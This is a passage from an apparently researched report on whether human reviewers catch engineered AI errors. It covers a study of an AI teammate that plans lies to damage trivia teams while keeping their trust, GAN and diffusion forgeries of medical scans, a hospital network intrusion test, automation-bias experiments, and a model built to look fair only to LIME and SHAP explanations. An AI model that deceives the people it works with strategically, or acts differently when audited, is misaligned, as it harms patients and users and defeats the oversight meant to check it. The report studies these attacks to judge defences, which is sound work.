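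The assistant planned its lies with one of two models of the players' trust. The simpler one, adapted from earlier work on trust in robots, draws a person's trust t in a teammate from a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

t ~ Beta(1 + wₛnₛ, 1 + w_f n_f)

Here nₛ and n_f count the teammate's right and wrong answers so far, and wₛ and w_f set how heavily each counts. Average trust is the first term divided by the sum of both. With both weights at 1, 8 right and 2 wrong answers give an average trust of 9/12, or 0.75, and one more error lowers it to 0.69. After 80 right and 20 wrong, one more error lowers trust by less than 0.01. Under this model, an attack that causes an error lowers trust less when the teammate has a long good record.

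The other model was a small neural network trained on the teams' earlier choices. It used the round number, who was right in the current round, and each teammate's average over the previous five rounds. It predicted how players divided their points better than the simpler model, which did worse on this measure than assuming an equal split. If people remember only the last few rounds, a long good record protects an attacker much less. The experiment doesn't show whether they do, because changing the length of memory made little difference to either model's accuracy.

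### How far the teams' scores fell

Thirteen teams faced the assistant that used the neural network, and they scored significantly lower on average in the last 15 rounds than in the first ten (p < 0.01). The scores of the twelve teams that faced the assistant with the simpler model also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The neural-network assistant did significantly more damage than the other (p < 0.05). The abstract of the version of *Learning to Lie* accepted for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, claims that both can effectively harm a team, which is too strong a claim for the simpler model given its p-value of 0.12.

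The 2025 preprint *Learning to Lie* shows the size of the falls only in charts. An unsigned online summary gives them as 24 per cent for the neural-network assistant and 15 per cent for the other, but these second-hand figures may be only approximate.

Harder questions probably do not explain the fall in scores, since the teams chose a similar mix of difficulties before and after round ten. But an assistant that is wrong more often will lower scores even if its errors are random, and no team played with an assistant that made more errors at random. The experiment therefore shows that teams did worse once a reliable assistant turned hostile, but not how much of the fall came from the assistant choosing its errors strategically.

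Under the neural-network attack, the teams steadily placed fewer points on the assistant's answers (p < 0.001 for the trend), but they did not learn to place more on their best player. *Learning to Lie* reports that the distrust came only after significant harm. The players saw the correct answer after every round, and the researchers expect greater harm where feedback is slower.

### Language models in the players' place

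The researchers also had four language models divide points as the players did. They gave each model the teams' chat, the answers each person and the assistant had chosen, and everyone's record. They left out the questions because the models might have memorised the answers in training. Over all 25 rounds, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly below the human teams and DeepSeek-R1 slightly above them.

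All four models scored significantly lower in the attack rounds. The prompt had warned them that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose, which the human players were never told. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason step by step before answering, had the largest drops, partly because they had been doing better before the attack. The researchers replayed lies that the assistant had planned against people, so an attack planned against the models themselves might do more harm. The models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may resist better.

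A language model could instead watch the team and warn it. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) tested this on records of the same 25 teams in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*. Models without extra training judged every round harmless when they saw one round at a time. When the models saw stretches of five or ten rounds, the best classified about 82 per cent of them correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

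### From students and online workers to professional reviewers

The main strength of the bird experiment is that it randomly assigned people to see different attacks, so the timing of the attacks caused any real difference in reliance. The trivia experiment mostly compares each team with itself before and after the switch, so fatigue or boredom could have affected the scores.

Neither experiment involved professional stakes. Participants in the bird task earned a base rate of $1.20, and a wrong answer hurt nobody. Radiologists know their subject far better than online workers know birds, and would probably catch more errors when they check. But they also have a queue of cases and may check less often, so the effects in a hospital could be larger or smaller.

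The attackers in these experiments had information that real attackers would often lack. Lu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, including its training data. The trivia assistant had access to the correct answer, and to which players had it, before choosing its own. An attacker outside a hospital would seldom know what the radiologist thinks of a scan, and might not know the true diagnosis either. *Learning to Lie* acknowledges that its attack would be largely ineffective in real settings because it needs accurate and immediate information.

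Attacks were also far more common than a working reviewer should expect. They affected almost a third of the images in the first phase of the bird experiment, and the trivia assistant was hostile in 15 of 25 rounds. People had only ten rounds with a well-behaved trivia assistant, while a clinician may use an aid for months or years. Neither experiment can show how a person reacts to one engineered error after thousands of correct answers.

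In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so the check rate was close to 1 by design, at least within the limits of what they knew. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent opinion, and would then miss even the errors on easy images that participants in the bird experiment were well placed to notice.

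## Reader studies of altered medical images

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a set of images, and researchers compare the answers with what is already known about each image. Several groups have run such studies with medical images they deliberately altered. The results depend mostly on whether the alteration left the signs of disease in place or forged them.

### X-rays altered to fool only the classifier

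Pal and colleagues altered chest X-rays with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to recover pictures from noise. Their program adds noise to a compressed copy of a real X-ray and reconstructs the image with guidance from a short text prompt. It adjusts only the numbers that represent the prompt until a classifier gives a wrong answer, and it keeps the successful version that is closest to the original.

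They measured the damage with the AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the AUC of three classifiers.

| Task | Classifier | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis only | DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis only | ResNet | 0.76 | 0.56 |
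| Atelectasis only | EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Many diseases | DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Many diseases | ResNet | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Many diseases | EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Five of the six scores fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues was much weaker against ResNet, lowering its score on atelectasis only to 0.73. Retraining on altered images raised EfficientNet's score on many diseases from 0.44 to 0.54, still far below its original 0.80. In one example, the classifier labelled an X-ray showing effusion (fluid around the lung) as emphysema, and in another it reported an enlarged heart on a normal X-ray. These results do not give a value for s because they are AUCs, not flip rates.

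Pal and colleagues report that 95.9 per cent of readings in the atelectasis test were unchanged, but they do not say how many clinicians or images this figure is based on. If there were 49 images and the reading changed for two, for example, the true share could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent.

An unchanged reading may also be wrong, as when a clinician misses atelectasis on both the original and the altered X-ray. If radiologists read 90 per cent of originals correctly, and an alteration changes their reading in 4 per cent of cases, the catch rate would be about 86 per cent.

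Even at that rate, an independent reading would usually find the error. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that experts may catch such attacks easily, because the AI's wrong answer does not match the unchanged picture. But a radiologist has to read the picture to notice the mismatch.

### The quarter of images that the clinician read differently

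Pal and colleagues report in their abstract that 73.8 per cent of readings in the test on many diseases were unchanged. They give no breakdown there, so the reason for the other 26 per cent is unclear.

The generator rebuilds the whole X-ray, so it could have weakened or created a shadow while searching for a version that misled the classifier. The attack on many diseases also had a harder goal, because it succeeded only if the classifier missed every disease present.

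The clinician may instead have been inconsistent, since people sometimes read the same image differently on two occasions. A reading that covers many diseases has more chances to differ, and the classifier in this test covered 15. If the clinician judged all 15, and each judgement had an independent 2 per cent chance of changing, about 74 per cent of images would keep the same reading. Pal and colleagues do not report a second reading of unaltered X-rays, which would show how much of the change came from the clinician.

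The explanation affects how far a hospital can rely on human checks. Suppose 74 per cent of the altered images contain invisible perturbations, with a catch rate of 0.95, and the rest are in effect falsified evidence, with a catch rate of 0.1. The average catch rate is then 0.73. With a flip rate of 0.9, a radiologist who checked every image would let through about 25 per cent of attacks, compared with 4.5 per cent if all the changes were invisible.

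### Fine detail that networks use and radiologists ignore

An altered X-ray can mislead a classifier but not a clinician if the two rely on different parts of the image. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, tested whether they do by blurring mammograms (breast X-rays), which removes fine detail and leaves the broader shapes. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams once, with each exam's blur chosen at random from nine levels. Five neural networks read every exam at every level.

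For soft tissue lesions such as masses, blurring did not affect the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and less able to distinguish malignant cases from others. Much of the fine detail the networks used lay outside the areas radiologists had marked as most suspicious. An attacker who changes only such detail could therefore alter the network's answer without changing the evidence a radiologist uses.

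The results differed for microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks. Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks worse, so Makino and colleagues could not tell whether the two rely on different features. If both need the fine detail, an attack that alters it is more likely to mislead the radiologist as well. This is an inference from the effects of blurring, since the study did not include attacks.

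*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* reports that a small alteration to 150 chest X-rays lowered a classifier's accuracy from 89 per cent to about 61 per cent. An attempt to remove the attack by blurring the altered images lowered accuracy further, to 35 per cent, which is about what guessing among three diagnoses would give. According to the paper, blurring destroyed the fine texture the classifier depended on.

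### Claims that nobody would notice

Like *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) claims invisibility without a proper test on clinicians. It concludes that its altered images are stealthy enough to deceive human experts, based on ratings by three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, who scored 30 altered images for each type of scan. The interns gave the new method an average of 3.5 for preserving image quality, compared with 3.1 and 1.5 for two earlier attacks. These scores rank the attacks against one another but do not measure what share of the images an experienced radiologist would take for genuine. Ghosh and colleagues call for further validation with clinical experts.

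### Forged tumours and the diagnoses that followed

Other researchers have used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to forge signs of disease in medical images. A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one to produce fake images and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used generative adversarial networks to add lung cancers to some CT scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that 60 were forged. They spent about ten minutes on each scan. The researchers also ran the same scans through a cancer-screening AI that had won a $1 million competition.

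| Type of scan | Radiologists who diagnosed cancer | AI diagnosed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, no cancer | 0 of 30 readings | 0 of 10 scans |
| Genuine, cancer | 29 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 scans |
| Cancer inserted | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 scans |
| Cancer removed | 9 of 90 readings | 4 of 30 scans |

The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of genuine scans, but they reached the diagnosis the forger wanted in 170 of 180 readings of forged scans. The paper's claim that the AI was completely fooled is slightly too strong, because the AI still reported cancer in four of the scans from which the researchers had removed it.

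These results suggest that a radiologist who checked every scan would catch about 1% of inserted cancers and 10% of removed ones.

The radiologists judged that all of the inserted cancers needed follow-up and that about a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A biopsy could expose the error because the attacker cannot alter the patient's tissue, but only after an unnecessary procedure and a frightening diagnosis. A follow-up scan is a weaker check, because an attacker who still controls the images can forge that scan too. Mirsky and colleagues say an attacker could even simulate a tumour's growth from one scan to the next. If the attacker instead removes a cancer from the scan, the patient may get no further test.

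Mammograms were harder to forge at first. In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (Becker, Jendele et al., 2018), three radiologists rated how likely each image was to show cancer. On very small images (256 by 256 pixels), the forgeries lowered one radiologist's AUC from 0.85 to 0.63, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The other two did no worse on the forgeries, but their AUCs on the originals were only 0.75 and 0.67.

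On larger images, of 512 by 408 pixels, all three radiologists did worse on the forgeries, and their scores fell from 0.77–0.84 to 0.59–0.69. However, they could also tell which images were forged, with AUCs of 0.92 or more, because the GAN had left visible grid patterns. It helped that they already knew the results of the first round and roughly which flaws to expect. The images were still far from clinical quality, since a real mammogram has about a hundred times as many pixels.

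Zhou and colleagues later forged mammograms with about 12 times as many pixels as those larger images, though still fewer than a clinical mammogram. They first trained an AI to classify genuine mammograms, and it correctly identified 44 of 74 images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. They then altered the images that it had classified correctly:

- When they removed the signs of cancer from the 44 images, the AI changed its answer on 42 (95.5 per cent).
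- When they inserted signs of cancer into the 319 images, the AI changed its answer on 209 (65.5 per cent).

Together, the forgeries fooled the AI on 251 of 363 images, a flip rate of 69.1 per cent. This rate is for a single AI that had already missed 30 of the 74 real cancers. Its AUC was 0.82 on the genuine images and, with the forger's intended diagnosis counted as correct, 0.94 on the forged ones. The AI responded to the forged signs much as it would to real ones, so making it more accurate on genuine images would not necessarily protect it.

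### Telling forged images from genuine ones

A radiologist who cannot see the true diagnosis in a forged image may still recognise the image as a forgery. Zhou and colleagues tested whether five breast-imaging radiologists could identify forged mammograms, without asking them for a diagnosis. After a warm-up with genuine images, the radiologists labelled 436 mammograms, about half of them forged, as real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 genuine images beside their forged versions, with the differences displayed, and labelled 440 new images.

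| Radiologist's experience | Forgeries recognised, before training | Forgeries recognised, after | Genuine images accepted, before training | Genuine images accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the radiologists recognised between 29 and 71 per cent of the forgeries. They correctly labelled between 53 and 82 per cent of all the images, forged and genuine, while guessing would have given about 50 per cent. The most experienced radiologist recognised the fewest forgeries.

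Training had mixed effects. Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved, recognising many more forgeries while still accepting almost all genuine images. The one with 13 years called more images fake, both forged and genuine, so accuracy stayed about the same (58 per cent before, 57 per cent after). The least experienced radiologist recognised fewer forgeries after training. The training showed paired images without explanation, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that better teaching would help.

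About half of the test images were forged, which makes the results look more useful than they would be in a hospital. The best of the five radiologists recognised 71 per cent of forgeries and wrongly rejected 6 per cent of genuine images. If one mammogram in 1,000 were forged, this radiologist would raise about 60 false alarms per 1,000 images and have about a 70 per cent chance of catching the one forgery. Zhou and colleagues consider extra false alarms tolerable if radiologists catch more forgeries, but at this rate a clinic would soon stop investigating alarms.

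After the first trial, Mirsky and colleagues asked the three radiologists whether they had seen anything abnormal in the scans. Only one had, and he mentioned noise in a single scan. The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to look for fake and removed cancers in 20 more scans, half of them forged.

The warning helped with inserted cancers but hardly at all with removed ones. According to the paper's introduction, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60 per cent of patients with inserted cancers and 87 per cent of those with removed cancers, but the results section gives attack success rates of 70 and 90 per cent. With only five scans of each kind, each read by three people, one reading could shift a figure by nearly seven percentage points. When the radiologists looked for places where a cancer had been, they found two and wrongly reported five others. A good removal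 leaves what looks like ordinary tissue, so a suspicious reader has no tumour to examine.

Crude forgeries are much easier to spot. One of the radiologists examined 20 further scans, ten of which contained real tumours copied automatically from other patients. He identified all ten forgeries because the copies did not fit the surrounding anatomy, but he also rejected three of the ten genuine scans. Current forgeries may be harder to recognise, because the GANs in these studies date from 2021 or earlier and can leave visible flaws, which is partly why Pal and colleagues chose a diffusion model.

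### How an attacker could reach the images

An attacker must alter an image before the AI or the radiologist opens it. In 2018, Becker and colleagues argued that the technology was not yet advanced enough to make such an attack imminent, but they wanted hospitals to secure their systems before the technology reached that point. Their doubt was based largely on image quality, and later results on CT scans and larger mammograms have weakened it.

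Mirsky and colleagues separately tested whether an attacker could get access to scans at one hospital, with its full permission. They entered the radiology department at night and, in 30 seconds, hid a small device on the connection between a CT scanner and the hospital's image archive. The hospital's system sent scans unencrypted, so they could intercept a scan of a medical dummy. Within ten minutes they had also collected the passwords of more than 27 members of staff. The supplier of the archive software, which had over 2,000 installations, confirmed that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic.

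The researchers also found 1,849 medical-image servers and 842 archive servers that anyone could reach from the internet. These figures are from 2018 or 2019, and hospitals may have improved their security since. Digital signatures that let viewing software detect altered scans were already available, but the researchers had never seen a hospital archive use them.

A criminal with the access needed to forge tumours might not bother, because they could instead demand a ransom for the hospital's data or edit the AI's answer on its way to the radiologist, and neither requires a convincing fake cancer. The stronger case for concern involves people who already handle the images. Mirsky and colleagues describe a claimant who alters their own scan to collect on a disability policy, and they note that a small clinic would be an easier target for this than a hospital. They also cite a 2018 industry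 report that attributed 56 per cent of cyberattacks on healthcare to insiders.

### Reading an altered image beside the AI's wrong answer

None of these studies reports a clinician diagnosing an altered image while seeing the AI's wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues tested the AI and the radiologists separately and left the effect of forgeries on radiologists' diagnoses to future work. Mirsky and colleagues gave the same scans to both, but treated the AI as a fourth reader whose answers the radiologists did not see. Ghosh and colleagues came closest. Their interns scored both the AI's misleading text and the quality of the altered image, but they were rating the attack rather than making a diagnosis.

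The missing experiment matters because the AI's answer could change the catch rate as well as the check rate. If an invisible perturbation makes the AI report "no finding", a radiologist who does look at the image might dismiss a faint shadow they would otherwise have reported. If a tumour is forged, the radiologist might treat the AI's agreement as a second opinion, although the same forgery fooled them both. Researchers have mostly studied how clinicians respond to wrong advice in separate experiments. A hospital that combines a catch rate from one of these studies with a flip rate from another assumes that radiologists read an image equally well whatever the AI tells them.

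## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

Researchers can measure how wrong AI advice affects clinicians by changing only the advice and leaving the medical image unaltered. This puts clinicians in much the same position as an attack that invisibly perturbs the image. The share of wrong answers they correct estimates qc, the chance that a reviewer checks the evidence and finds the error.

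### Mammograms with the wrong grade suggested

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps to decide a patient's next steps. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

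| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen no difference in skill. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

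These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with unaided reading. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded half of the images correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and right advice raised it by about the same amount.

Other experiments leave the same uncertainty. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed correctly 62.5 per cent of the time with correct advice and 40.0 per cent with incorrect advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free suggestions, although all had completed 20 hours of AI training.

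### Glaucoma photographs with and without advice

Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, also measured how clinicians did without advice. Forty-five ophthalmologists looked at 120 photographs of the back of the eye, with 30 seconds for each, and judged whether the eye had no, mild, moderate or severe glaucoma. At least a week later they judged the same photographs in a new order, this time with an answer that they believed came from a highly accurate AI. The researchers made 30 per cent of these answers wrong, always by one step on the scale.

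Without advice, the ophthalmologists were right on 48.4 per cent of all the images. With advice, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 47.9 per cent when it was wrong. Right advice therefore raised their accuracy by 15.5 points, and wrong advice lowered it by half a point, which was not a significant difference.

Trainees and experts differed in ways the averages do not show. Trainees scored 66.5 per cent with right advice and 41.5 per cent with wrong advice, while experts scored 62.3 and 52.7 per cent. The reported gains between the two trials imply that trainees scored about 45 per cent unaided and experts about 51 per cent. Wrong advice would then have lowered trainees' scores by roughly three points without lowering experts' scores. Everyone had seen the photographs before, so practice may have hidden some of the harm, as Kashiwagi and colleagues acknowledge.

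The unaided score shows whether an AI that is sometimes wrong leaves clinicians worse off than no AI. An attacker who flips the answer, however, replaces good advice with bad, so a clinic that already uses the aid would lose the full 16 points on the attacked cases. The ophthalmologists also left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected, mainly because they often misjudged severity on their own, and reviewers who miss that many errors are a weak safeguard even if they do not defer to the AI.

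### Cancers that a commercial AI missed

Other studies that also tested clinicians without AI found more harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that 259 US clinicians made significantly less accurate treatment decisions with inaccurate AI predictions than alone. A group led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham found a large drop in performance in mammography, but only for one type of error.

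*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) asked ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to interpret 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, the readers interpreted the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI's errors were genuine, but the researchers chose cases so that it would fail often. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and wrongly marked 14 others.

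On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. On the AI's 14 false alarms, their median specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) rose from 21 to 39 per cent, so they made fewer mistakes with the wrong prompt than without it.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a mammogram that suggests a reason. The AI marked areas of a healthy breast with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked the case as suspicious when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, in which case the "false alarm" was in effect good advice. A forged alarm with a score of 95 might have a different effect.

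### A rough share of errors that deference lets through

The missed cancers allow a rough estimate because the same readers judged the same cases with and without wrong advice. Take 100 cancers like those the AI missed:

- Working alone, readers would find 71 and miss 29, so c is about 0.71.
- With an AI that marks nothing on the tumour, they would find 39 and miss 61, so qc is about 0.39.
- Deference therefore accounts for 32 of the 61 misses. It costs readers 32 of the 71 cancers they would have found, or 45 per cent.

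If an attacker could make the AI miss such a cancer nine times out of ten (s = 0.9), the attack would succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.55. If the AI's failure to flag the cancer had no effect on the readers, the probability would be 0.26.

Dividing 0.39 by 0.71 gives a check rate of 0.55, but the readers did not necessarily skip 45 per cent of the images. Their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a fall of about 6 per cent. They looked almost as actively with the AI but found far fewer cancers, so the AI's failure to flag cancers may have lowered the catch rate more than the check rate. The estimate of 0.55 for the attack is the same however the loss is split between the two rates.

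The same calculation gives very different results across the experiments, partly because the comparisons differ.

| Experiment | Compared with | Correct in the comparison | Correct with wrong advice | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | Right advice | 79.7% | 19.8% | 75% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | Right advice | 82.3% | 45.5% | 45% |
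| Kashiwagi and colleagues | Right advice | 63.9% | 47.9% | 25% |
| Kashiwagi and colleagues | Unaided | 48.4% | 47.9% | 1% |
| Taib and colleagues, missed cancers | Unaided | 71% | 39% | 45% |

The 45 per cent estimate for missed cancers could be too high for a typical engineered error. A cancer that a good AI misses without being attacked is probably hard to see, but an invisible perturbation can make the AI miss an obvious one, which a reader should find more easily. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with AI aids and might learn to search more carefully where the AI marks nothing.

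It could also be too low, because the readers may have remembered some cases from the first round. The AI was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, which gave them more reason to doubt it than they would have on a normal working day. The figures are medians from ten people and 14 cancers, so chance could have moved them in either direction.

### Clinicians who give up a correct answer

Some experiments record the clinician's own answer before showing the advice, which reveals how often people abandon a correct judgement. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations and shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36 per cent) when they saw it before reading the image. When they read the image first, they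 revised a correct reading towards the wrong advice in 61 of 180 cases (34 per cent).

In those 61 cases, the radiologist had checked the evidence and reached the right answer, then abandoned it. To stop an engineered error, a reviewer must therefore find it and be willing to overrule the AI. A catch rate from a study without AI advice doesn't measure that willingness.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure for experts who judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7 per cent, an expert dropped a correct judgement because of wrong advice. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in a fifth of them, the 38 reversals would be 34 per cent of the cases with wrong advice, close to the result in mammography. Time pressure did not make these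 reversals more frequent, though the experts' estimates were further off when they had to hurry.

### Doctors who make the AI's mistake without seeing it

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. A diagnostic assistant listened to every consultation. The doctor could see its suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations, and it ran in the background in the other 120. The researchers used difficult cases and planted no errors, so the wrong suggestions were the assistant's own.

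The visible suggestions were wrong in 51 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (57 per cent). The hidden suggestions were wrong in 47 consultations, and doctors made the same mistake in 19 of those (40 per cent), so deference probably doesn't account for all 29 matches in the visible group. Some cases probably misled the doctors and the AI in the same way.

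After adjustment, the difference between the two groups was 17 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to 37, so chance could explain it (p = 0.09). If the difference is real, visible suggestions swayed about 28 per cent of the doctors who would not otherwise have made that mistake. Overall, doctors still did better with the assistant, listing the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75 per cent of consultations, compared with 62 per cent without it. The study's listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

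An exploratory analysis found that the assistant helped most on the hardest cases, while doctors did about 8 points worse with it on the easiest quarter. An attacker can make the AI fail on easy cases too. Few doctors would make the same mistake on such a case without the AI, so deference would explain most of the answers that match the AI's wrong one.

### Physicians who saw their patients' outcomes

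In the model by Fan and colleagues, feedback protects reviewers because they rely less on the AI after seeing it fail. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested the value of feedback in two experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they were doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but both groups responded to it identically. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

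In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered either way, so the drug was useless.

| Result | Drug works: "high" label | Drug works: "low" label | Useless drug: "high" label | Useless drug: "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
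| True effectiveness | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, a typical doctor withheld the drug from about ten more patients with the "low" label than with the "high" one. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five patients out of 60 failed to recover because of a meaningless label.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been reasonable, because the doctors knew nothing else about the disease. In the first experiment, a typical doctor also gave the drug to only about 17 patients with the "low" label, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. Small samples are a weaker excuse in the second experiment, where a doctor could compare about 35 treated patients with 25 untreated ones and see similar recovery rates. Doctors still rated the drug well above zero for both label groups.

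These results show a limit of feedback, because no single patient's outcome revealed that a label was wrong. The error appeared only in recovery rates across many patients. An attacker who causes errors that look like ordinary bad luck could therefore keep a reviewer's trust even when the reviewer learns every outcome.

The effect may not be specific to AI. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, internet users made similar mistakes with labels that were not described as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) also cites work by Gaube and colleagues, in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was attributed to an AI or a human.

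### How an attacker's errors would differ

As in the bird and trivia experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than it would be in an attack. In three of the studies, about 30 per cent of it was wrong. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, so in this respect the experiments probably understate how often clinicians would defer to an attacker's wrong advice.

Other conditions in the experiments could overstate the effect of wrong advice, because clinicians at work can usually consult the patient's history, earlier images and colleagues, and their mistakes affect real patients. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane's group regards its results as evidence that wrong advice sways radiologists, not as an estimate of how often this happens in screening.

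Deference also varies between groups of clinicians. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) reports that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, and contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI. An attacker who can influence who reviews a case would steer it to someone likely to defer, such as an inexperienced radiologist.

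Researchers who shift the AI's answer by one category keep the error plausible, but an attacker who wants a cancer reported as a healthy breast may need a larger, more noticeable error. The attacker can compensate by choosing images in which the cancer is faint. Suppose clinicians accept 20 per cent of the AI's errors on clear images and 70 per cent on faint ones. An experiment with errors split equally between the two kinds would find that clinicians accepted 45 per cent, but an attacker who altered only faint images would succeed with 70 per cent of the errors that reached a clinician.

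## Experiments with manipulated explanations and confidence scores

In the clinical experiments, researchers changed the AI's answer but not the image. An attacker can also keep the answer and change the explanation or confidence score shown with it, which can make a wrong answer look as if it needs no checking or a right one look doubtful.

### What a feature-attribution explanation shows

Suppose a bank's AI predicts that a loan applicant will repay. A feature-attribution explanation gives a number for each of several facts about the applicant, such as income, savings and age. The number is positive if the fact counted towards the prediction and negative if it counted against it. A loan officer will probably accept the prediction more readily if a large number appears beside "income" than if it appears beside "gender".

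LIME and SHAP are two popular methods that produce such numbers for any model without looking inside it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe how they work:

1. The method makes many altered copies of the applicant's record. LIME adds random noise to the values, and SHAP replaces a random selection of them with typical values.
2. It collects the AI's answer for each copy.
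3. It fits a simple weighted sum to those answers and reports the weights as the explanation. LIME counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. SHAP chooses weights that add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

The AI's answer depends on the real record, but the explanation depends on altered copies of it, so an attacker who controls how the AI treats the copies can change the explanation without changing the answer. Attackers can also replace the displayed numbers directly if they control the reviewer's screen.

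### A biased model that looks fair

Slack and colleagues exploited the fact that the altered copies look unlike real records, so that a second classifier can learn to tell them apart. They combined two models:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is a biased model that decides purely by race or gender, and ψ is a harmless one that ignores both. The combined model, e, discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the altered copies of their data that LIME and SHAP use.

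The researchers tested the attack on public data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They counted it as successful when the explanation ranked a harmless feature first instead of race or gender.

| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | SHAP version gave the same answers as f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
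| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME gave the same answers as the biased model, while the version built to fool SHAP changed up to a quarter of them. A model built to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP, so an auditor might expose it by using a method the vendor had not prepared for. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack.

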